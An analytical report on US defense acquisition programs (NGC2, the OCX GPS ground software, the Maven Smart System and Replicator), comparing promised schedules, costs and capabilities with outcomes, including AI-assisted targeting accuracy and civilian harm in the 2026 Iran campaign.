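The Army said that ten months of feedback from two divisions had informed its choice of Anduril. Lockheed Martin had led development of another version with the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. According to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*, the 4th Division's version was new, while the 25th's was built on an upgraded older network. The 25th is also a light infantry division, whereas the 4th has tanks and other armored vehicles. Any difference in performance could therefore have come from the software, the radios or the kind of unit using them. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reports that officials had described the two efforts as complementary rather than competitive.

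Selection is still some evidence of performance, since a buyer who has watched a product for ten months is more likely to choose it if it works. This evidence is weaker if the buyer would often choose a product that does not work. Boeing and SAIC, for example, won a competition to lead FCS, but no brigade ever received it. Suppose the Army had an 80 percent chance of choosing Anduril if its data layer would work in combat, and a 60 percent chance if it would not, because price, speed and existing contracts also influence the choice. Learning that the Army chose Anduril should then raise a 50 percent estimate that the data layer would work to only 57 percent. The Army did have an existing agreement that let it buy up to $20 billion of Anduril's products over ten years, which made Anduril convenient to choose.

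GAO reports that the Army had rated both prototypes as low in technical risk, but that rating did not cover NGC2's affordability or schedule. The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. In August 2026, GAO found that the Army had neither a detailed schedule nor an estimate of the lifetime cost. Equipping the 4th Division will cost over $1 billion. At that price, 11 divisions would cost more than $11 billion, not counting the corps or later support, though lighter divisions should be cheaper. The Pentagon replied that the Army now had a schedule by unit and was validating a cost estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans*. In October, Anduril won a five-year contract, with a ceiling of $1.8 billion, to extend NGC2, beginning with I Corps, which commands units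 in the Pacific. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the first period is worth $162.8 million.

| Promise | Function | Date | Who forecast the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGS-A with fusion and top-secret data in each brigade, as tested in 2012 | Partly met | Not scored | DOT&E warned about reliability but thought the system ready for production |
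| NGC2 prototype for one division within 11 months | Partly met | Met | Anduril's team and the Army on the date |
| NGC2 in 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032 | Too early | Too early | |

DCGS-A is rated "partly met" because Release 1 reached units without the component that had failed. The NGC2 prototype was in use across the division by May 2026, within the 11 months, but its function is rated "partly met" because soldiers encountered faults in July. Chiulli's memo described the system's condition in September 2025, so it does not count as a forecast of these results. It also warned that an enemy was likely to get into the system undetected, but the vendors' repairs, if they worked, removed the conditions behind that warning.

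## The GPS control software OCX, 2010–2026

In February 2010 the Air Force hired Raytheon to write the Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX), software that was to run the GPS satellites by March 2016. The Space Force, which took over the program after the service was created in December 2019, formally accepted the software in July 2025. The Pentagon canceled it nine months later, before it had taken control of the satellites.

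### What OCX had to do

A GPS receiver calculates its distance from at least four satellites, using the time their signals take to arrive. Radio waves travel about 30 cm in a billionth of a second, so a tiny error in a satellite's clock can make the calculated position wrong. Monitoring stations around the world track the signals, and software at a master control station in Colorado estimates each satellite's orbit and clock error. Operators send corrections to the satellites through ground antennas.

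According to GAO's *GPS* (2015), the existing software could not control the new GPS III satellites or turn on some signals that satellites already in orbit were built to send. The most important of these was M-code, an encrypted military signal that is stronger than the older ones and harder to jam or fake. The Air Force also wanted much better protection against cyberattack. Block 1 of OCX would control the satellites and the basic modern signals, and Block 2 would add full M-code and another civilian signal.

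### The forecasts

The table compares the official date for Block 1 with the dates other forecasters expected. From 2016, the official dates also cover Block 2, because the Pentagon merged the two blocks. The figures come mainly from GAO's 2015 report, the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR) Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX)* (2016) and GAO's *Global Positioning System* (2019). The review teams worked for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and the program did not have to follow their advice.

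| Date of forecast | Official date for Block 1 | Official cost | Other forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | August 2015 | $886 million (contract) | |
| April 2012 | July 2016 | | August 2017 (review team, February 2012) |
| November 2012 | October 2016 | $1.6 billion (contract), $3.4 billion (program) | |
| September 2013 | December 2016 | | February to July 2018 (review team, March 2013) |
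| June 2014 | November 2018 | $1.7 billion (contract) | |
| December 2014 | July 2019 | Nearly $2 billion (contract) | November 2020 (review team, October 2014) |
| December 2015 | July 2021 | $4.2 billion (program) | June 2023 (Air Force cost analysts) |
| September 2018 | April 2022, or April 2023 at the latest | About $6.2 billion (program) | Further delay likely, perhaps past April 2023 (GAO, May 2019) |
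| December 2022 | May 2024 | | |
| September 2025 | By September 2026 | | |

The 2018 cost is calculated from GAO's finding that the program's cost had grown by about $2.5 billion, or 68 percent. The next table shows how much delay each period added.

| Period | Months elapsed | Months of delay added | Years of delay per year elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2010 to November 2012 | 33 | 14 | 0.4 |
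| November 2012 to December 2015 | 37 | 57 | 1.5 |
| December 2015 to September 2018 | 33 | 9 | 0.3 |
| September 2018 to December 2022 | 51 | 25 | 0.5 |
| December 2022 to September 2025 | 33 | Up to 28 | Up to 0.8 |
| Whole period | 187 | Up to 133 | Up to 0.7 |

OCX Block 1 was expected to take another 66 months when Raytheon won the contract and another 67 months at the end of 2015. The rate for those first six years was about 1.0, meaning that the expected finish moved back about a month for every month that passed. Over the whole period, a year of work brought the finish only about three and a half months closer. The completion date given in 2010 may refer to Raytheon's delivery rather than the later handover to operators, in which case the rate for the first six years is somewhat too high.

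The outside reviewers' forecasts were consistently closer than the Air Force's, but still too optimistic. The Air Force's own cost analysts made the most accurate early forecast in December 2015, when they projected a delay of 47 months. Air Force and Pentagon leaders agreed to plan for 24. In January 2019 Raytheon still expected the Air Force to accept the system by the end of June 2021. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which monitors contractors for the Pentagon, expected delivery 11 months after that. Acceptance came 49 months after Raytheon's date. GAO recommended a new independent assessment of the schedule in 2019, but the Pentagon declined, saying that its offices already monitored the program continually.

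### Why the work took so long

Raytheon won the contract over Northrop Grumman with a bid that proved far too low. The Air Force awarded the contract before anyone had completed a preliminary design, and it did not formally recognize the size of the underbid until it made its first detailed cost estimate in November 2012.

Cybersecurity explains much of the gap. Earlier programs had routinely received waivers from some of the Pentagon's security rules, and Raytheon expected the same, but the Air Force granted none. Raytheon officials told GAO that the company did not understand the full extent of the requirements until as late as 2013. Its developers had meanwhile used open-source code without making sure it complied, and fixing this took a great deal of rework.

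Raytheon also wrote the software in iterations, designing, coding and testing one portion at a time. This common commercial practice depends on systems engineering, the work of deciding what each portion must do and how the portions fit together. Raytheon had not finished that work. It kept moving difficult tasks to later iterations, so early progress looked better than it was. At the design review in August 2011, the Air Force examined only two of eight iterations. The Air Force also changed its specifications, and Raytheon estimated that nearly two-thirds of the requirements had changed by mid-2012.

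In January 2012 the Air Force disrupted the work further by ordering an early piece, Block 0, to launch and check GPS III satellites, because it expected the first satellite to be ready long before Block 1. Raytheon had to revise its development plan two years into the job, but the first satellite did not launch until December 2018. Older satellites also lasted longer than the Air Force had predicted, so the need behind the schedule was less urgent than it had seemed.

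Defects cost more to fix when developers find them late, because other code may already depend on the faulty part. Most OCX defects turned up in the later phases. The 2014 plan assumed that Raytheon would sharply reduce new defects and fix them within six months, but the company found defects faster than it could fix them. By July 2015 Raytheon said it had greatly reduced the backlog, but the backlog was still more than three times the size forecast in February. Inspectors from the contract agency traced part of the problem to Raytheon's code reviews, in which instructions were unclear and reviewers often worked alone instead of meeting to discuss the code.

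In 2016 the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology office, persuaded the program to integrate and test code continuously with automated tools. The time to build and test the software fell from four weeks or more to less than seven hours, but Raytheon still took five months to do four months of planned work. The schedule assumed 30 hours to repair a defect, but by late 2018 Raytheon was projecting 52. Raytheon also reported that it now caught 66 percent of defects in the phase that created them, up from 27 percent. CAPE, the Pentagon's independent cost office, found that after some early improvement the rate had dropped from about 53 percent to 24 percent. Raytheon then stopped counting defects that it found and fixed in the same phase, which made later figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

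### The 2016 breach

In March 2016 the program's official report showed cost growth of only 6 percent, measured from a baseline the Pentagon had raised five months earlier. On June 30 Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James declared a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach, meaning cost growth would exceed 25 percent, according to Inside GNSS's *Air Force Declares Nunn-McCurdy Breach on the New GPS Operational Control System* (2016).

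Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, certified the program on October 12, allowing it to continue. Defense News' *Raytheon's OCX Offering Survives Nunn-McCurdy Breach* (2016) reports that he found OCX essential to national security and saw no acceptable cheaper alternative. Officials had considered terminating the program but thought another ground system would take too long to design and field, according to GPS World's *DOD certifies GPS OCX program to Congress*.

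This decision was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight, since the old software could not yet operate a GPS III satellite. But the objection to termination concerned a new ground system, and the option that prevailed in 2026 was to keep upgrading the old one. The Air Force had already begun one such upgrade as a stopgap in February 2016, by which time OCX had cost about $2.5 billion, well under half of its eventual total.

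### Acceptance and cancellation

Raytheon finished writing the software for Blocks 1 and 2 in August 2019. By September 2020 it had tested the components against more than 10,000 requirements, according to the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR) Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX)* for December 2022. The program then had to change computers because IBM had sold the product line OCX used to Lenovo, a foreign-owned company, and the government considered this an unacceptable security risk. Raytheon qualified the software on the IBM machines in 2021, then began qualifying it again on Hewlett-Packard machines.

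A full rehearsal of the new factory tests began in August 2022, and only about half of the early tests passed. The navigation component did not work properly with other subsystems, and the whole system was unstable. The official report on these problems also described OCX as "performing well", although the program had already notified the Pentagon that it would miss its latest acceptable date.

Factory testing took almost three more years. GAO reports that the program office had to process multiple waivers and deviations when the Space Force accepted OCX in July 2025. Pentagon test officials told GAO that the system met all its main performance requirements except one, for "time-steering", which keeps GPS time accurate as the satellites' clocks drift. The Space Force planned to use the old system for this during the coming tests. The test officials supported acceptance, but they rated OCX's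 ability to survive a cyberattack as a high-risk area, even though better security had been one of the main reasons to build it.

The government then began testing OCX with the rest of GPS, including its satellites, ground systems and receivers. Testers tried functions that nobody had tested before, such as maneuvering satellites and scheduling, and the list of defects grew. Some affected M-code and satellite management. Between September and November 2025, the Space Force compared the work left on OCX with the work needed to make the old system meet the same requirements. It concluded that OCX carried much more schedule risk, and the Air Force's acquisition executive recommended canceling OCX.

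Work continued while the Pentagon considered the recommendation. DOT&E's *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise* notes that a trial of OCX controlling just four satellites had slipped into fiscal 2026. The office had too little data to judge whether the system was effective. On April 17, 2026, Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, ended the program. Colonel Stephen Hobbs, whose unit, Mission Delta 31, took part in the testing, said the problems "would put current GPS military and civilian capabilities at risk" (U.S. Space Force, *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control*, 2026).

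Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing 'insurmountable' challenges* quotes a spokesperson for RTX, Raytheon's parent company, responding to the cancellation. The spokesperson said that "Raytheon delivered the system in 2025" and had supported the Space Force since then. The statement is accurate in that the government did accept the software, but operators never received the promised capability.

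### Why software can pass one test and fail the next

In factory tests, Raytheon connected OCX to simulators of three classes of GPS satellite. A simulator reflects its builders' understanding of the satellite, so the software may pass a test despite an error if its developers made the same mistaken assumption as the simulator's builders. In 2022 analysts used data on real signals from OCX's 17 monitoring stations to conclude that OCX would meet more than 90 navigation requirements. But those stations only receive signals, so the data could not show whether OCX would command a satellite safely.

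Small risks also add up in a large system. Suppose each of 10,000 requirements met in the factory has a one in 10,000 chance of failing once the system is connected to other systems. If the failures are independent, the chance of having none is only 37 percent. Many failures would be minor, but people depend on GPS constantly, so the Space Force could not hand control of the satellites to OCX and repair serious faults afterward. OCX had also not passed its factory tests cleanly and arrived with known problems still to resolve.

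In 2019, GAO warned about the government testing that would follow acceptance. The program had allowed seven months for it, and its officials acknowledged that problems discovered late could double that time. Two earlier upgrades to the old system had taken 11 and 8 months, though the first involved much less software than OCX.

### Reconciling the two costs

The Space Force puts the program's cost at about $6.27 billion as of January 2026, including all of Raytheon's funding and other government costs such as testing. GAO says the Space Force spent more than $7 billion. Inflation probably explains most of the difference, because GAO's annual assessment uses fiscal 2025 dollars. The assessment reports that software cost $3.19 billion, or 41.27 percent of the total, which implies a total of about $7.7 billion. The program had spent over 90 percent of that, or at least $7.0 billion.

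The Space Force's figure appears to add up each year's spending without adjusting for inflation. The program received about $2.7 billion through fiscal 2015, or roughly $3.6 billion in 2025 dollars if prices rose by about a third between 2012 and 2025. Adjusting that portion alone raises the Space Force's total to about $7.2 billion. Bloomberg Law's *More Problems Found in RTX's GPS Satellite Control System* (2026) gives $7.6 billion, which is probably an estimate for the whole program rather than the amount spent.

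### The old system

While OCX was delayed, Lockheed Martin kept upgrading the software that OCX was meant to replace, which the Air Force had fielded in 2007. One upgrade, Contingency Operations, let operators control GPS III satellites, but only with the capabilities of earlier models. Another, M-code Early Use, provided the core of the M-code signal. Both added functions to the existing system, so operators did not have to wait for OCX to be finished before using them.

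These upgrades delivered less than OCX had promised, without full M-code or the additional civilian signals. GAO says that satellites already in orbit still cannot use some of their most advanced capabilities. The Space Force says that further upgrades will meet OCX's requirements, and it recently awarded Lockheed a $105 million contract for related work. The past upgrades are only moderate evidence for this forecast, because the remaining functions may be the hardest to add. In 2019 GAO found that the old software lacked modern cybersecurity protections.

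| Function | Date | Cost | Who forecast trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Missed | Missed | Pentagon review teams, Air Force cost analysts, the Defense Contract Management Agency and GAO on schedule |

Block 0 partly succeeded because it supported the launch and checkout of GPS III satellites from 2018. Function still counts as missed because OCX's main task was to control the whole constellation. Quantity has no mark because the Air Force ordered only one system.

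## Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video with AI. Troops used its software for years before the Pentagon made it a formal program, whereas the Space Force accepted OCX but never used it to run the GPS satellites. In 2026 the project's best-known product, the Maven Smart System, helped American forces strike thousands of targets in Iran. The evidence of a fielded capability is stronger for Maven than for any of the other cases. But most of that evidence concerns the system's speed and the number of targets it handles, and there is much less about how often it is right.

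### The models and the platform

The name Maven refers to both a set of image recognition models and the Maven Smart System (MSS). The models are programs trained on labeled pictures to draw a box around an object in new footage and name it. MSS is a platform built by Palantir, the company that had sued the Army over its intelligence software in 2016. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the models' detections are one of many feeds into MSS. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A potential target appears in a yellow box. The user can select it, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used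 to move detections by hand among eight or nine systems.

In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's language model Claude to classified networks, and Claude later powered the MSS functions that answer questions, search documents and suggest courses of action. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS repeats these figures without explaining how they were measured. The figures may not hold for later versions of MSS, because in 2026 the Pentagon told its vendors to remove Claude after Anthropic refused to permit "any lawful use" of it.

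Evidence that the platform works is weak evidence that its models work. A shared map can save hours of work even if the models recognize nothing, so a fast strike does not show that they are accurate. Good models can also be useless if nobody sees their results in time. Stanley (2026) made this point in *Written Statement for the Record*, his May testimony to a House subcommittee, saying that the world's best models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow".

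### The aims of 2017

When the project began, American drones were recording far more video than anyone could watch. Stanley recalls analysts spending sixteen-hour days looking for tiny anomalies. Maven's engineers thought that models could scan the video and alert an analyst whenever an object of interest appeared. This was a narrow promise, because the software only had to flag objects and a person would decide what they were. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the project, had a larger ambition. According to an interview with Manson in techyes' *Project maven military ai katrina manson*, he imagined a map of "white dots", each with its coordinates and whatever the military knew about the place.

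In July 2017 the Pentagon's news service reported that Maven would have algorithms in a war zone by the end of the year. The project met that date. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that the models reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December.

Stanley calls the engineers' original idea "correct but insufficient", because analysts still had to move the results from one system to another. By 2020 the software had begun to close that gap. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reprints the opening of a Bloomberg article about an exercise in North Carolina that summer. A program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm the choice, then sent a message to a rocket launcher. The exercise connected a detection to a weapon, but a test on one old tank at a training ground is little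 evidence of accuracy.

### How exercises changed the software

The soldiers came from the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters whose units are among the first to deploy in a crisis. In late 2020 the corps began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, and it had held at least ten by the time Army Times published *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) gives the fullest account of the exercises, based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and observation of one development exercise. Each exercise started with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

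Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so soldiers soon tried each change. The officer in charge set goals for each cycle and left the requirements open. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged the project more by how efficiently it handled targets than by development milestones.

The largest change was in the software's purpose. The Army had first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with Maven, but Cukor wanted to connect intelligence with operations. The corps was willing to work with him on this, so the work turned toward artillery. This caused friction because the intelligence community had planned to use the money differently. Soldiers were also skeptical, and one said the technology didn't work.

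Palantir's engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them to use the system and noted what frustrated them. Probasco thinks this is probably why the interface was easy to learn and followed the corps's procedures. At least 21 companies took part in the project, which sometimes gave rivals the same task, including two interface developers and several makers of image recognition models. In 2021 other services connected their software to the platform, and in 2023 NATO members joined an exercise. A feature that limits what users can see according to their role and clearance helped them take part. The Army's NGC2 prototype, on which Palantir also worked, lacked such controls in 2025.

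Soldiers also learned when to distrust the models. They noticed that performance fell as the weather changed, and they worked with developers to improve it. At other times they switched off models that had become less accurate. This reflects well on the soldiers, but in an exercise somebody knows where the targets are and can check the models' results. In combat nobody can check them that way, as Patriot crews found in 1991, so a gradual loss of accuracy would be harder to notice.

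Most of Probasco's interviewees had built, bought or used the system, and she chose it as a success story. Her account is strong evidence about how the software developed but weaker evidence about how well it performs.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted claim about MSS comes from the same study. Probasco writes that the corps used it to match the performance of the "time-critical targeting cell" from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a group that handled targets likely to move or disappear. The corps did this with roughly 20 people, while the earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of the system's productivity, but it quotes Probasco and so doesn't independently confirm the claim.

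Taken literally, the claim means that output per person rose a hundredfold. But Probasco does not define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, time per target or something else, and she gives no performance figures for either cell. The headcounts may also cover different kinds of staff. The 2003 number could include people who supported the cell from elsewhere, while the 20 apparently do not include the vendors' engineers or the people who prepared the models and data. If 180 such people did part of the work, the gain would be tenfold. The 2003 cell was also fighting a war, whereas the corps was firing at practice targets. Probasco also does not compare how many of each cell's choices were wrong.

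A large saving is still plausible, since software is good at moving data between systems. Cukor has said that analysts once spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. If MSS eliminated all the gathering, the same analyst could do about 33 times as much analysis, which is a third of the gain in the staffing claim.

Army leaders hope MSS will let a unit make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people divided that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

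### What the accuracy figures mean

The best-known accuracy figures come from Bloomberg's 2024 article. According to the summary in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Bloomberg reported that the objects were tanks and that the models' rate fell below 30 percent in snow. According to the newsletter, the training pictures came mainly from deserts, and success rates dropped elsewhere. The newsletter does not give the number of images, their quality or the time the analysts had, all of which could change the comparison.

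A success rate for tanks also leaves out false alarms, and without the false alarm rate, nobody can tell how much to trust a detection. Suppose an area contains 100 tanks and 9,900 other vehicles. If the models find 60 percent of the tanks but mistake 1 percent of the other vehicles for tanks, they will flag 60 real tanks and 99 false ones, so most of the yellow boxes would be wrong.

Models that are worse than people can still be worth using. Suppose analysts have time to look at only a tenth of the images. They would find 84 percent of the tanks in that tenth, or about 8 of the 100. If the models scanned everything and the analysts checked every flag, they would confirm about 50 of the 60 tanks flagged, assuming they recognize flagged tanks as often as any others. This is a good argument for Maven, but it assumes that the analysts have enough time to check every flag.

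The 2024 figures are old by the standards of AI, and the models have probably improved since then. CSIS says that "by all accounts" MSS now performs much better, and Stanley testified that AI is often more accurate than an analyst working alone. Neither gives a number, so these statements provide no basis for replacing the 60 percent figure for tanks with a specific higher one.

### The air campaign against Iran

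On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. CSIS says MSS helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 by the one-month mark. Stanley told Congress that MSS and a related data platform had enabled strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets" in a matter of weeks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said MSS identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

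Use on this scale is hard to dismiss. A commander has a strong reason to abandon software that fails during a war, and Central Command kept using MSS. In March 2026 the Army announced that it would teach MSS in its schools, and the deputy defense secretary ordered that it become a program of record, with a regular place in the budget. In May, Stanley reported more than 50,000 users. The Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion for MSS and a companion system for fiscal 2027.

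Even adoption figures vary by source. Palantir said the number of users had doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS applied that rate to the May 2025 total of 20,000 and estimated a current total of about 80,000. Stanley's figure implies slower but still very fast growth, with the number doubling in roughly nine months.

The evidence that MSS caused the high volume of strikes is weaker. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS, but does not show where the earlier figure comes from. The number of strikes also depends on aircraft, missiles and plans drawn up before the war. After the first day the campaign averaged only about 400 targets a day, which may mean that planners had prepared many of the initial targets in advance. CSIS describes the first thousand targets as ones that American forces struck with the system's help, whereas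 The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes them as ones that the system suggested.

Stanley's claims about speed are also difficult to check. He said that the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and that it had cut the time to synchronize targeting in Central Command's region "from weeks to hours". Both claims may be true if they describe different steps, but he did not say where either measurement starts and ends. His office manages MSS, so his testimony deserves the same caution as any program office's. He told Congress that the question was no longer whether AI-enabled warfare works but how to expand it. His statement contains no figures for misidentified targets or civilian deaths.

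### Speed, correct identification and civilian harm

Throughput is the number of targets a system can process in a given time. Accuracy is the share of those targets that are what the user believes them to be. Higher throughput with the same accuracy produces more errors. If 99 percent of the 13,000 targets in Iran were correctly identified, 130 were not. Civilian harm is a separate measure, because a strike on a real military target can also kill civilians nearby.

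Another American experiment, an exercise called DASH-2 that did not involve Maven, compared AI tools with a headquarters staff at planning strikes on a set of targets. The staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. The tools were therefore about 400 times as fast per plan. But not all of their plans were fully workable, and the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Staff could easily miss such errors if they checked the plans nearly as fast as the tools produced them.

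Hitting many targets correctly may not win a war either. O'Connor reports that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had said the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. In November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. His criticism is of the strategy, and it would apply even if the targeting system had been perfectly accurate.

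### Known errors

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor said the three men inside were farm laborers on their way home. He lost an arm, and the other two died. The American military rejected his claim. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was in it. A test that scored only detection would count this case as a success.

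Shabibi also used data from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, to compare American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the numbers for the two years before and the two years after.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
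| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities"; strikes there had previously required near certainty. The Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used the models. The data are some evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but for these reasons they do not show that it made strikes more dangerous.

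The worst known error came on the first morning of the war with Iran, when at least two missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but has said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard base.

The school building had once stood inside the base. Air Force Times reports that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, based on satellite images analyzed by Amnesty International. American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes there years earlier, but the people preparing the strike missed the note because the military's systems were not connected. The Pentagon's target-development software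 also carried alerts to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three people told CNN that officials had ignored these alerts for "expediency".

Sources disagree about AI's role in the strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argue that people would have selected a fixed site like this in advance, and that the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. Both accounts could be right. If the database listed the school as a military facility, software using that database could recommend it no matter how well the models recognized images. The pace of the campaign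 would then have left people less time to discover the mistake.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to MSS afterward, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes another Bloomberg report. The platform can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use, but it still cannot correct the official databases by itself. These changes address the right problem, but no one has yet published a measure of how many bad targets they catch.

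Nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian harm team, which looks for such errors, shrank from ten people to one. A short list of confirmed mistakes is therefore weak evidence that mistakes are rare. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the risk depends mainly on whether anyone checks the result afterward, and less on whether a person or a machine made the decision.

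### Independent testing and the score

DOT&E's reports provided the failure rates for DCGS-A, but the public case for MSS does not draw on such reports. Neither Stanley's testimony nor CSIS's explainer cites a DOT&E evaluation of the system. This may be partly because MSS grew out of experimental contracts, outside the acquisition path that legally requires major programs to complete an operational test. A contractor, MORSE Corporation, tested the software continuously, but Probasco does not report the results. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the project in 2022 and praised its contract management, which is separate from the software's accuracy. Program-of-record status may lead to more formal testing, but DOT&E now has far fewer staff to oversee it.

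| Promise | Function | Date | Who forecast the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that flag objects in drone video, in a war zone by the end of 2017 | Partly met | Met | The project's leaders on the date |
| MSS as one platform that joins data sources and speeds up targeting | Met | Not scored | Cukor on the value of joining intelligence with operations |

The models earn "partly met" because they reached units on time but, as of 2024, missed many tanks and did much worse in snow. MSS earns "met" because thousands of ordinary users rely on it and the war in Iran confirmed that it can support a very large campaign. Quantity and cost have no marks because the early promises did not specify a number of users or a price. The mark for MSS covers only its developers' goal of a faster way to move from a detection to a strike. Someone who considers correct identification part of any targeting system's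 function would choose "partly met" until the Pentagon publishes error rates.

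## Replicator and American drones in Ukraine

Unlike Project Maven, the Replicator initiative began with a numerical target. On August 28, 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said that within 18 to 24 months the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems in more than one domain, such as air and sea. Greenwalt's *DOD's Replicator Program* (2023), written testimony to a House subcommittee, quotes the announcement. The 24 months ended in late August 2025, by which time troops had apparently received only hundreds of the systems. Anduril, one of the suppliers, had also sent drones to Ukraine, where they faced Russian jamming.

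### The promise and the forecasts

Hicks wanted large numbers of "attritable" systems, cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them, to help offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. According to TWZ, she said they should keep working as a distributed force when communications were poor or cut off. The next week she said the initiative would need no new funding because the Pentagon would expand existing programs, as Defense Daily's *Replicator Initiative To Field Thousands Of Drones Won’t Need New Funding* reported. The Pentagon first asked to move $300 million from other accounts. It then obtained $200 million in fiscal 2024 appropriations and requested $500 million for fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

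The Pentagon has named only some of the systems it chose for Replicator. Those named include AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a drone that circles over an area until its operator selects a target for it to dive into. Anduril supplied the Altius-600, a winged drone that can carry sensors or explosives, and the Ghost X, a small reconnaissance helicopter.

*Can It Work?* (2024), a House Armed Services Committee transcript, records testimony about the plan from three outside analysts in October 2023. All three liked its aims. William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute said the odds were "pretty much stacked against success" and that the initiative would fail unless the Pentagon took it outside the normal purchasing and budget rules. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute thought the biggest challenge would be getting the vehicles, their command software and their networks to work together.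 Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security expected the bureaucracy to have trouble with the type of system, the quantity and the speed the plan called for.

Officials were more confident. In 2024 Hicks pointed to the initiative's progress, and SOFX, a military news site, described it as on track. In a release late that year, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) repeated the goal of "multiple thousands" by August 2025.

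### How many arrived

T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase of Replicator, gave the fullest public account of it a week before the deadline. At the event transcribed in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), he said that his team had delivered hundreds of drones by the time he left a couple of months earlier, and that thousands more were on contract and still being built. He called this "sort of mission accomplished". But Hicks had promised to field the systems, and the drones still being built had not been fielded.

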